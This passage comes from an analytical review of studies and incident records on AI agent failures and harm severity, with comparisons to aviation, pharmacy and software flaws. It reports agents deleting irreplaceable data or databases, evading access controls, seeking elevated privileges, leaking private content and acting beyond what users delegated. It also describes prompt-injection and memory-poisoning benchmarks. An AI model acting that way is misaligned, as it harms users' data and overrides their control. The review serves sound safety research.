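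The necessity figure is probably close to true by definition, because a judge would rarely call a deletion unsafe if the task required it. The 97% figure is more interesting, but it covers only actions the judge had already classed as unsafe. Unlike the *AURA-Eval* results, it therefore can't show whether acknowledging a risk goes with safer behaviour.

The two judges disagreed widely about how common such harm is. One found an irreversible, destructive action in 3 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs (0.3%), and the other found one in 14 (1.2%). It is also unclear how the audit found candidate actions. The researchers describe a keyword scan that proposed actions for the judge to review, but they also report that pattern matching alone would miss 77% of the unsafe actions.

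The audit doesn't link failure families to severity, and it couldn't do so for most of the unsafe actions. Gemini assigned failure types only to steps that people had marked as mistakes, and 54% of the unsafe actions happened on steps marked as correct. That leaves about 30 unsafe actions across ten families. The action family also includes a category called "destructive action", so any link between that family and severe harm would come partly from the definition.

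More than half of the unsafe actions could count as correct steps because the annotators marked a step as a mistake only if it led the agent away from a solution. In one run, closely resembling the disk-space run, an agent ran out of storage while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion helped the agent finish, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

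A method that predicts task failure well may therefore be useless for predicting harm. TRAVERSE describes a small model, Scout, trained on the step labels. Using Scout to choose among an agent's attempts at terminal tasks raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%, but the paper does not report whether the chosen attempts were any less harmful. If the training runs resemble the audited ones, over half of the unsafe actions in Scout's training data were labeled correct.

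In *AgentS4D*, agents failed the user's task slightly less often in unsafe runs than in safe ones. This July 2026 benchmark planted malicious content in office tasks and ran 328 cases on 20 combinations of model and agent software. Agents completed the task in 97% of the 4,461 unsafe runs and 91% of the safe ones, so a reviewer who looked first at failed tasks would have found few of the unsafe runs.

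### Severity grades that follow from the label

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that classifies failures and assigns each a severity, which sounds like a direct test. Its four severity levels (catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible) come from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. The design also draws on failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and rate the consequences of each.

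The trial used an early-stage agent system that checks company documents for an audit. The system ran 220 times on synthetic documents, and 100 of those runs contained a planted error, such as a wrong total. Eight automatic monitors checked the system's logs for anomalies. The full design combines severity with the probability and breadth of a failure, but this trial used severity alone.

Each finding's severity depended only on which monitor produced it, because the team had given every monitor a severity level in advance. All 23 findings from a monitor of incomplete data extraction were critical, for example, and all 74 from a monitor of processing times were marginal. Assigning severity this way makes a label predict it perfectly, whatever the failures actually did.

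Boston and colleagues do not report how accurate the severity levels were, and they had no independent grades to check them against. They report that human reviewers would need to look at only 243 of 10,453 findings, but 220 of those came from a fault in the simulator, which counted hidden system files as documents and so made every run look as if half of its documents had gone missing. The monitors also responded the same way to documents with and without planted errors. Boston and colleagues attribute this to defects in the audit system, which applied an invoice template to every document and so hid the effect of the errors. Their trial may help teams decide what to repair first in an unfinished system, but it is not evidence that failure data can predict severity.

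Severity depends less on the label in *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents harmless tasks and simulated ordinary errors, such as missing files, denied permissions and web pages that no longer existed. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. Under the same grading, there was only one such behaviour in 406 successful runs without errors.

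GPT-5.4 mini sorted the unsafe behaviours into 13 types and graded each one as low, medium or high. It did both in a single answer, and its instructions contained separate severity guidance for each type. Four types could never receive a low grade:

- getting around a website's access controls or rate limits
- trying to gain elevated privileges
- weakening the security of a connection
- disclosing private content.

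These rules are sensible for reporting incidents, but they guarantee that the four types are rated fairly severe on average. Even a harmless attempt to use administrator rights would be rated medium severity.

Jha and colleagues compared a model's judgements of 260 behaviours with those of experts. After they completely rewrote the severity guidance, agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.963 for the type of behaviour and 0.822 for severity. The experts and the model used the same grading scheme, so the agreement shows that they applied it consistently, but not that someone who saw only the effects would give the same grades.

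The 13 types also mix failure modes, such as trying to gain elevated privileges, with harms, such as disclosing private content. The study has no separate label for harm, so it can't compare failure-mode labels with harm labels. Severity covers attempts as well as completed effects, because the general guidance allows a medium grade for an action that a control blocked.

### Severity by type of behaviour

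The published counts for each type of behaviour combine medium and high severity. The table gives these counts for six of the 13 types, from 912 runs of four agent systems powered by GPT-5. Missing web pages were the error in 480 of those runs, and each of the other six errors had 72 runs. The last column shows what the counts would be if missing pages had also had 72 runs and each type of behaviour had occurred at the same rate as in the 480.

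| Behaviour | Medium or high cases | Cases with equal numbers of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting third parties | 192 | 96 |
| Searching the web beyond the task | 176 | 49 |
| False or unsupported claims | 110 | 38 |
| Disclosing private content | 104 | 104 |
| Reading local files beyond the task | 93 | 90 |
| Trying to gain elevated privileges | 66 | 66 |

Web searching drops from the second most common type in the original counts to the seventh of 13 in the adjusted counts, and disclosure of private content rises from fourth to first. The ranking depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose to simulate most often.

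Neither column measures how severe a typical case is. That would require counts of low-, medium- and high-severity cases for each type. Those counts would at least show whether contacting third parties was usually worse than searching the web, although the grading guidance would still influence the answer.

It can be hard to predict damage from the type of behaviour, as an incident from the study's preparation shows. A researcher's website lacked a text file that an agent had to read, so the agent went to the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One file contained a safety benchmark with requests for help in making a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, and the episode eventually involved university administrators and campus security. The same search of another researcher's account would probably not have turned up such requests.

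In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate levels of severity, from minimal to critical. They started with ordinary computer tasks and had language models reword the instructions, keeping them realistic and harmless, until an agent did something unsafe. In one case, a user asked for a restricted account on a server, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole server.

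The main results break severity down by agent and kind of task, not by type of behaviour. Between 58% and 87% of the starting scenarios led to harm, depending on the agent, the kind of task and the model that did the rewording. Among the harmful runs, the share with high or critical severity varied much less, from about 13% to 18%. Agents that were easier to push into unsafe behaviour did not cause much worse harm when they misbehaved.

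The search method may explain part of this steadiness. Language models proposed a target harm for each scenario and kept only the scenarios with plausible and sufficiently serious targets. The rewording then stopped at the first success, so the method didn't search for the worst thing an agent might do. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 also come from only 60 scenarios per kind of task.

The severity grades also need a separate check. The same automatic evaluator classified runs as harmful or not and graded the severity of the harm. Three researchers reviewed a sample and confirmed 79.5% of the harmful verdicts in it, but their criteria seem to have covered whether the evaluator had interpreted the run and the harm correctly, not whether it had assigned the right severity level.

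Jones and colleagues also exclude slips, such as an agent clicking "Delete" when it means to click "Save". They study cases in which an agent deliberately takes an unsafe step because it has misjudged what the user wants. The exclusion suits their purpose, because they expect better models to make fewer slips, but their data can't show whether slips do more or less damage than misjudgments about what the user wants.

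The harmful runs were grouped by recurring pattern, such as vague requests to clean up files that led agents to delete too much. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 437 successful rewordings fell into 29 clusters, or about 15 per cluster. If about 15% of them caused high or critical harm, each cluster would contain only two or three severe cases on average. The patterns also combine the wording of the request with the agent's response, so either could explain a link between cluster and severity.

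### Unsafe rates by source, strategy and intended harm

*AgentS4D* has the cleanest set of labels among these studies, although none of the labels is a failure mode. Each case has a risk source (such as a web page or the agent's stored memory), an induction strategy (the method used to influence the agent, such as impersonating someone in authority) and a target harm (what the attack was meant to cause).

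The table compares how often runs were unsafe under each label. The rates leave out inconclusive runs and most safe runs in which the agent may never have come across the malicious content. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how much each label explains of the variance in whether a run was unsafe.

| Label | Lowest unsafe rate | Highest unsafe rate | Gap | Variance explained |
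|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source (6 categories) | 62.3%, a tool service | 91.8%, long-term memory | 29.6 points | 5.5% |
| Induction strategy (6 categories) | 68.7%, overriding instructions | 81.8%, waiting for a trigger | 13.1 points | 1.4% |
| Target harm (9 categories) | 65.0%, external communication | 82.1%, destructive action | 17.0 points | 1.4% |

Risk source separates safe from unsafe runs better than strategy or harm does, but it still explains little. The results for strategy and harm may be due in large part to chance. All 20 combinations of model and software ran the same 328 cases, so a few unusually easy or difficult attacks can noticeably change a category's rate.

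These rates measure how often an attack worked, not how much damage it did. Destructive action has the highest rate, but it isn't necessarily the most severe harm, and the researchers warn that their harm labels are not ordered by severity. The standard for "unsafe" also varies with the target harm. A blocked attempt can be enough for privilege escalation and unauthorised access, while data leakage usually requires evidence that the information appeared in an output or reached an outside service.

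To try to isolate the effect of the risk source, the study compared 32 sets of cases with the same task, strategy and target harm but different sources. Within these sets, the unsafe rate differed between sources by 40.6 percentage points on average. Nearly every set contains just two cases, and each combination of model and software ran each case once, so this figure means that the two cases received different verdicts about 41% of the time. This is not strong evidence that the source matters, because two unrelated verdicts, each with a 68% chance of being "unsafe", would differ about 44% of the time (2 × 0.68 × 0.32). Only repeated runs could show how much of the difference is due to the source.

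Comparing specific sources by averaging over all 20 combinations is more informative because random differences tend to cancel out. In five matched sets, 73% of runs were unsafe when the malicious content came in an add-on skill for the agent, compared with 32% when it came from a web page, but those sets cover only two tasks.

The risk source also made a large difference in *Agent Meltdowns*, where nobody was attacking the agents. Unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity occurred in 11% of runs with a missing software dependency and 92% of runs in which a website limited the agent's requests. The tasks differed as well as the errors, so this isn't a controlled comparison either. But together the two studies are a good reason to include the risk source in the base forecast before testing whether a failure or outcome label adds anything.

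*AgentS4D* has no direct failure label. The closest equivalent is the stage at which evidence of unsafe behaviour appeared, with seven stages that include planning, tool use and changes to stored state. Rules assigned these stages after each run, partly from the run's other labels. For instance, every unsafe run that targeted stored memory or settings has evidence at the stage for changes to stored state. When the researchers removed evidence that came only from the other labels, the share of unsafe runs with evidence at two or more stages fell from 98% to 72%. Comparing the stages with the target harms would therefore be partly circular, because the harm labels helped determine the stages.

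### Released data that could support a direct comparison

No published study appears to have directly compared failure-mode labels with outcome labels as predictors of harm severity. Several teams have released material that could make the comparison quicker to do, but each set lacks something essential to it. *AgentS4D* would have been a strong candidate because it is large and records what changed in each run, but it was published without its data.

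| Released material | What it offers | What a severity study would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| TRAVERSE | 1,423 real agent runs, with human labels for each step or for the first mistake | Harm categories, severity grades, and failure labels for unsafe actions on steps marked as correct |
| AutoElicit-Exec, from Jones and colleagues | 132 runs in which people confirmed unsafe behaviour | Separate failure and harm labels, severity grades from people who have not seen them, and safe runs |
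| Code and test environment from Jha and colleagues | A way to produce new runs with seven kinds of error | A harm label separate from the behaviour, and severity rules that do not depend on either |
| *ATBench* | Failure and harm labels for 497 unsafe trajectories | Severity grades, and actions that a real agent chose |

AutoElicit-Exec needs the least new work because people have already confirmed the harm in every run. The agents also worked on real desktop software, where graders can see what changed. But if about 15% of the runs are severe, as in the main results, the set has only about 20 severe runs. That averages between one and two for each of the 14 failure modes in *ATBench*, so a team could compare only a few broad groups.

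TRAVERSE has many more runs, but few of them contain serious harm. The 65 unsafe actions came from the full collection of 2,518 runs, and the released benchmark includes just over half of those runs. TRAVERSE would be most useful as a source of ordinary mistakes, which could show how often each type of failure does no damage.

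## What incident records show, for AI agents and in older fields

Unlike sandbox tests, incident records cover real harm to people and businesses, such as when an agent deletes a company's database. But they leave out most runs in which the same behaviour did no damage. For example, nobody files a report when an agent pays an invoice without asking and the invoice turns out to be correct. Incident records therefore can't show how often a failure mode leads to harm.

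Incident records can also distort severity, because people are more likely to report serious harm than mild harm. Suppose two failure modes each cause 1,000 cases of harm, 10 of them severe, and 8 of each mode's severe cases become public. The first mode happens inside private accounts, so only 10 of its mild cases become public. The second involves embarrassing public posts, so 99 of its mild cases become public. In the public record, 44% of the first mode's cases are severe, compared with 7% of the second's, although the true rate is 1% for both.

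### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. It counts Replit's deletion of a customer's database as realised harm, but not a demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, because nobody documented any harm to a customer. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm.

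The share of incidents with realised harm rises steeply with autonomy. It is 8% for both assistants that respond to a user's request and copilots that need approval for important actions, 24% for semi-autonomous systems such as Replit's agent, and 54% for fully autonomous ones. One possible explanation is that autonomy makes agents' failures much more harmful.

Kumar and colleagues warn against this conclusion because the records reached the public in different ways. Some describe attacks or accidents in real use, while others describe weaknesses that researchers reported to the vendor or demonstrated themselves, usually without hurting anyone. The table combines the published counts into these two groups.

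| Records with realised harm | Assistants | Approval-gated copilots | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Attacks and accidents in real use | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |

The steep rise in realised harm disappears when events in real use and researchers' findings are considered separately. At every level of autonomy, most events in real use involved harm and almost none of the researchers' findings did. Events in real use make up 8% of the records for assistants and 56% of those for fully autonomous systems, nearly the same as the shares with realised harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that every autonomy level had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares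 with realised harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

These adjusted figures don't show that autonomy is harmless either. An accident usually enters the registry because somebody suffered from it. Of the 92 accidents with no attacker, 87 resulted in realised harm. Controlling for the disclosure route is therefore close to controlling for the outcome, which would hide any real effect of autonomy. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know how many runs each kind of system completed without incident.

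Comparing failure modes in the registry raises the same problem. Security researchers look for attacks such as prompt injection, while unprompted deletions tend to become public after they have destroyed something. A table of failure mode by realised harm would therefore make deletions look far more dangerous than attacks, even if both did equal damage in use. A single publisher can also affect the result. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm.

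The registry also has no severity grade. The sources contain too little information about reversibility and financial loss for analysis, and the field for the agent's tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records. A second person reviewed every label but could see the first person's choices, so there is no measure of independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

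### One failure mode, many consequences

Annotators could apply failure modes consistently in a larger collection from Carnegie Mellon University. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public repositories, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, and grouped similar breakdowns into 12 failure modes. Two authors then labelled 139 incidents separately. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy.

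In 453 incidents the system had low autonomy, meaning that the user took part in each of its contributions. In another 242 it had high autonomy, meaning that it acted on its own between points of human involvement. All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels, and the table shows five of them.

| Failure mode | Incidents (high autonomy) | Low-autonomy example | High-autonomy example |
|---|---|---|---|
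| Going beyond what the user delegated | 261 (91) | An image tool lightens an Asian student's skin when asked for a professional headshot | An agent asked to find cheap eggs buys a dozen for about $31 |
| An error that nobody notices in time | 152 (38) | A consultancy delivers a government report with invented references | A coding agent's faulty access check ships in more than 170 apps |
| Insufficient user control | 81 (36) | A speaker plays loud music at 2 am until police unplug it | Replit's agent deletes a database during a code freeze |
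| No time to intervene | 60 (54) | A phone alert names a darts champion before the final | An agent deletes a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
| No effective repair | 42 (20) | A chatbot's false accusations against a journalist return after three days | An agent erases an entire drive while clearing a cache |

These examples suggest that an incident's failure mode doesn't determine its severity. A premature sports result and the loss of a company's data and backups have the same label. Severity varies widely even at the same level of autonomy. Buying the eggs and publishing an attack on a volunteer who had rejected a coding agent's code were both high-autonomy overreach.

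Still, Wang, Zhu and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate how each failure changes, not to represent typical cases. If 95% of incidents with no time to intervene were disastrous and 5% were trivial, the label would predict severity very well, but the table of examples could look the same. Measuring how much the label narrows the range of severity would require severity grades for all 695 incidents.

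The comparison of autonomy levels is also qualitative. At high autonomy, the incidents include irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the agent. In one case, an agent testing a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent, and that the same model can fail differently in another configuration.

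That is plausible, but some of the most serious incidents in the collection involved low-autonomy systems that only held conversations. A 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died while travelling to meet a chatbot that had claimed to be real, and a 14-year-old died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to a companion chatbot. Low-autonomy systems can also harm people other than their users, as happened to the journalist in the table. High-autonomy incidents are more recent, so differences between the levels may partly reflect newer products and changes in what journalists report.

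The failure mode "no effective repair" applies when the affected people cannot undo an action, correct it or get a remedy. If a study's severity grade depends on reversibility, this mode will predict severity partly by definition. The failure modes also overlap, so one incident can have several labels, which would further complicate the study.

The collection is incomplete too. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, they found 23 more eligible incidents. At that rate, the search missed about 230, or a quarter of all eligible incidents in the two repositories. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes, which suggests that the categories are adequate even though the counts are too low.

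### What incident reports should record

Public reports often lack the information needed to assign a failure label. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the Copilot email attack as an example. Copilot could have mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Both failures lead to the same leak, and an investigator cannot tell from the public advisories which one occurred.

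Their framework traces incidents to three kinds of cause. System factors include training and the software around the model, while contextual factors include the task, tools and information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. To tell them apart, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep:

- activity logs, with prompts, reasoning, actions and the outputs of other software components
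- system documentation, with the exact model version and a history of changes
- tool information, with the permissions the agent had, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

The tool's state is especially useful for judging severity. In the disk-space run, it would show which folders disappeared and whether a snapshot existed, so a grader could rate the damage without seeing how the agent behaved.

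Logs may be deleted before anyone needs them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for detected violations of its usage policies. If a company discovers after three months that an agent corrupted its accounts, it may be able to measure the damage easily but not establish the failure mode. Any comparison of the two labels would then leave out harms that take months to discover. Longer retention would help but would reduce users' privacy.

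Even the public databases that classify both causes and harms can't yet support a full comparison. The AI Incident Database hosts separate taxonomies for each, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Definitions of an incident also differ, since the database accepts near misses while the OECD's definition requires actual harm.

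A harm category can also determine how officials handle an incident without measuring its severity. Under the EU's AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, companies have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Treating these deadlines as a severity scale would rank an infrastructure disruption above a death.

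Wang, Zhu and colleagues want incident databases to add fields for the agent's autonomy level, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, and whether a checkpoint existed. They also want fields for whether the outcome could be undone and who bore it. Those last two fields would let an analyst apply most of a scale like L0 to L6.

Reports of near misses, such as blocked or repaired failures, would show some of the harmless outcomes that incident databases leave out. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting these reports in AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. To estimate risk, developers would also have to count ordinary runs, for example by searching a month's logs for every deletion made without confirmation.

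### Aviation accidents

Aviation provides the best evidence from an older field on whether the type of error predicts severity. In *Human Error and General Aviation Accidents*, Wiegmann, Faaborg and colleagues (2005) studied US accidents from 1990 to 2000 in general aviation, which is mostly private and recreational flying. An error or violation by the crew played a part in all 14,436 accidents they studied, of which 3,256 were fatal.

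At least two of seven trained pilots independently classified the causes of each accident using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which divides unsafe acts by pilots into four categories. Skill-based errors are slips in handling the aircraft, decision errors are poor choices, perceptual errors are misjudgements of things such as distance or height, and violations are wilful departures from the rules. The raters agreed more than 85% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Human-factors experts then checked the labels and changed fewer than 4%.

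The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Unsafe act | Share of all accidents | Share of fatal accidents | Fatal when present | Fatal when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | 79.2% | 80.6% | 23% | 21% |
| Decision error | 29.7% | 29.5% | 22% | 23% |
| Perceptual error | 5.7% | Under 4% | Under 16% | 23% |
| Violation | 13.7% | 30.5% | 50% | 18% |

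Only violations were strongly associated with death. The odds of a violation were 4.55 times as high in fatal accidents as in non-fatal ones (95% interval 4.11 to 5.02). Yet the violation label explained only about 7% of the variance in whether an accident was fatal (Cramér's V of 0.26), because most fatal accidents involved no violation. Skill-based errors, by far the most common category, had almost no association with severity.

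More specific labels separate fatal from non-fatal accidents much better. These counts are of causes, so one accident can contribute more than one.

| Specific error | Category | Fatal | Non-fatal | Share fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing directional control, usually on the ground | Skill-based | 20 | 2,018 | 1% |
| Failing to compensate for wind | Skill-based | 23 | 1,046 | 2% |
| Losing control in the air | Skill-based | 654 | 665 | 50% |
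| Not following procedures | Violation | 75 | 176 | 30% |
| Flying by visual rules into conditions that require instruments | Violation | 305 | 53 | 85% |

Much of this extra precision probably comes from the setting. When a plane swerves on the runway, its occupants are likely to survive because it is already on the ground. A pilot who loses control at altitude may have made a similar mistake, but a crash from that height is more likely to kill the people on board. An agent label such as "deleted a production database without asking" would predict severity better than "acted without confirmation" because it includes what was at stake. It is unclear whether that label would predict severity better than a forecast that already took the database into account.

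The categories can also hide a dangerous problem. HFACS classifies spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of the aircraft's position or motion, as a physical state, not an error. Of the 279 accidents that involved it, 245 were fatal. Investigators often failed to record the perceptual error that followed, so many of these accidents are missing from the perceptual-error category. Including them would probably have made perceptual errors look deadlier than average instead of less deadly.

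*Human factors analysis of Australian aviation accidents* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2007) applied HFACS to ten years of accidents and only partly reproduced the US result, even though it used the same categories and the aircraft were similar. Violations were again more common in fatal accidents, but so were decision and perceptual errors, a pattern the US data did not show. About 11% of the Australian accidents were fatal, compared with 21% in the US sample.

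Both studies looked only at accidents, so they can't show how often pilots break rules and land safely. The coders worked from accident reports, which would usually have revealed whether anybody died. That knowledge could have affected whether they saw a flight into bad weather as a wilful violation or a poor decision. Cause data can be selective in other ways. Investigators examined only 338 of 1,595 German accidents and serious incidents in detail, according to *A new scoring system to predict fatal accidents in General Aviation*.

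The finding about violations is difficult to apply to agents that ignore explicit prohibitions, because wilfulness is hard to establish for an agent. The possible harm also varies more with agents. A small plane usually puts a few people at risk, whereas an agent's unauthorised message can reach one colleague or every customer. Who and what an action affects may therefore matter more for agents than it did for these pilots.

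### Medication errors

Medical reporting systems collect near misses, which agent databases mostly lack. *Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists* covers 9,046 reports from South Korea. Pharmacists or patients caught 88.3% of the errors before anyone took the medicine, and only 400 errors caused harm.

The stage where an error occurred was strongly related to harm. Prescribing accounted for 89.5% of the reports but 10.0% of the harmful errors, while dispensing accounted for 6.7% of the reports and 73.3% of the harmful errors. So about 0.5% of the reported prescribing errors caused harm, compared with about 48% of the dispensing errors.

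This gap may reflect where checks take place and which mistakes people report, so it does not show that pharmacists make worse mistakes than doctors. A pharmacist checks a doctor's prescription before handing over the medicine, but may learn of a dispensing error only after the patient has taken it. If a company's guard reviews outgoing emails but not deletions, the company's incident log could show a similar gap between email and deletion errors.

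In another set of reports, a medicine's danger only weakly predicted how much harm an error did. *High-alert* medicines are those most likely to cause serious injury when misused. *Medication errors related to high-alert medications in a paediatric university hospital* reports that 46.7% of 743 errors with these medicines did no harm, compared with 50.9% of 1,389 errors with other medicines. Across all recorded consequences, the association with medicine type is real but weak (Cramér's V is about 0.09). Staff may take more care with dangerous medicines and catch mistakes earlier, much as guardrails can make an agent's dangerous failures look mild.

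Neither study can show whether a wrong dose is usually worse than a wrong drug, because they compare stages and medicines instead of types of mistake. These types can also be hard to separate. For *A text mining approach to categorize patient safety event reports*, reviewers of 3,861 reports had to merge the 14 error types in a standard US taxonomy into eight because some reports were too vague to distinguish between similar types, and a single report could still fit as many as six.

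### Software flaws

Software security has a close equivalent of failure modes in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of coding mistake. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of individual flaws from 0 to 10. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021) explains that the CVSS base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with its impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score therefore measures potential severity, not the damage attackers caused.

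Flaws of the same type can have very different scores. *A Large-Scale Study of IoT Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2023) matched 12 weakness types found in code for internet-connected devices to 3,595 published flaws. The table shows two of these types.

| Weakness type | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 3.1% | 71.0% | 18.4% | 7.6% |
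| Incorrect type conversion (CWE-704) | 1.2% | 78.8% | 6.1% | 13.9% |

An engineer who knew only the weakness type would guess "medium" for both integer overflows and incorrect conversions. That guess would be right more than 70% of the time but would miss every high or critical flaw. Which type ranks as more severe also depends on the cutoff, since integer overflows are more often high or critical (26% against 20%), but incorrect conversions are critical nearly twice as often. Two weakness types are too few to show how well the whole CWE list predicts severity.

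Rankings of "dangerous" software weaknesses can obscure how severe each type is. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* examines one score that multiplies a weakness type's frequency by its average severity (CVSS) score. A common, moderately severe weakness can therefore rank above a rare but much more severe one.

The severity scores may not be independent of the weakness labels either. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared scores from the US National Vulnerability Database with those from the companies and other organisations that register flaws. The two sources' severity scores for a flaw were more likely to differ when their CWE labels also differed. This may be because assessors who understand a flaw differently both label and score it differently, or because the label influences the score. Either would make weakness types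 look more predictive than they are.

Errors in the NVD's CWE labels are unlikely to create a false link between weakness type and severity. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) found that label quality was about the same at every level of CVSS severity and did not depend on whether attackers had exploited the flaw. Nobody appears to have checked this for agent failure labels.

CVSS would be a poor scale for testing outcome labels, because its impact score is built from kinds of harm. A loss of confidentiality, for example, is close to what agent evaluators call a privacy harm, so an outcome label would predict part of the score by definition. Findings about software flaws also have limited application to agents, because a flaw stays in the code until someone fixes it and assessors can examine it repeatedly, whereas an agent may make a mistake in one run and not in the next.
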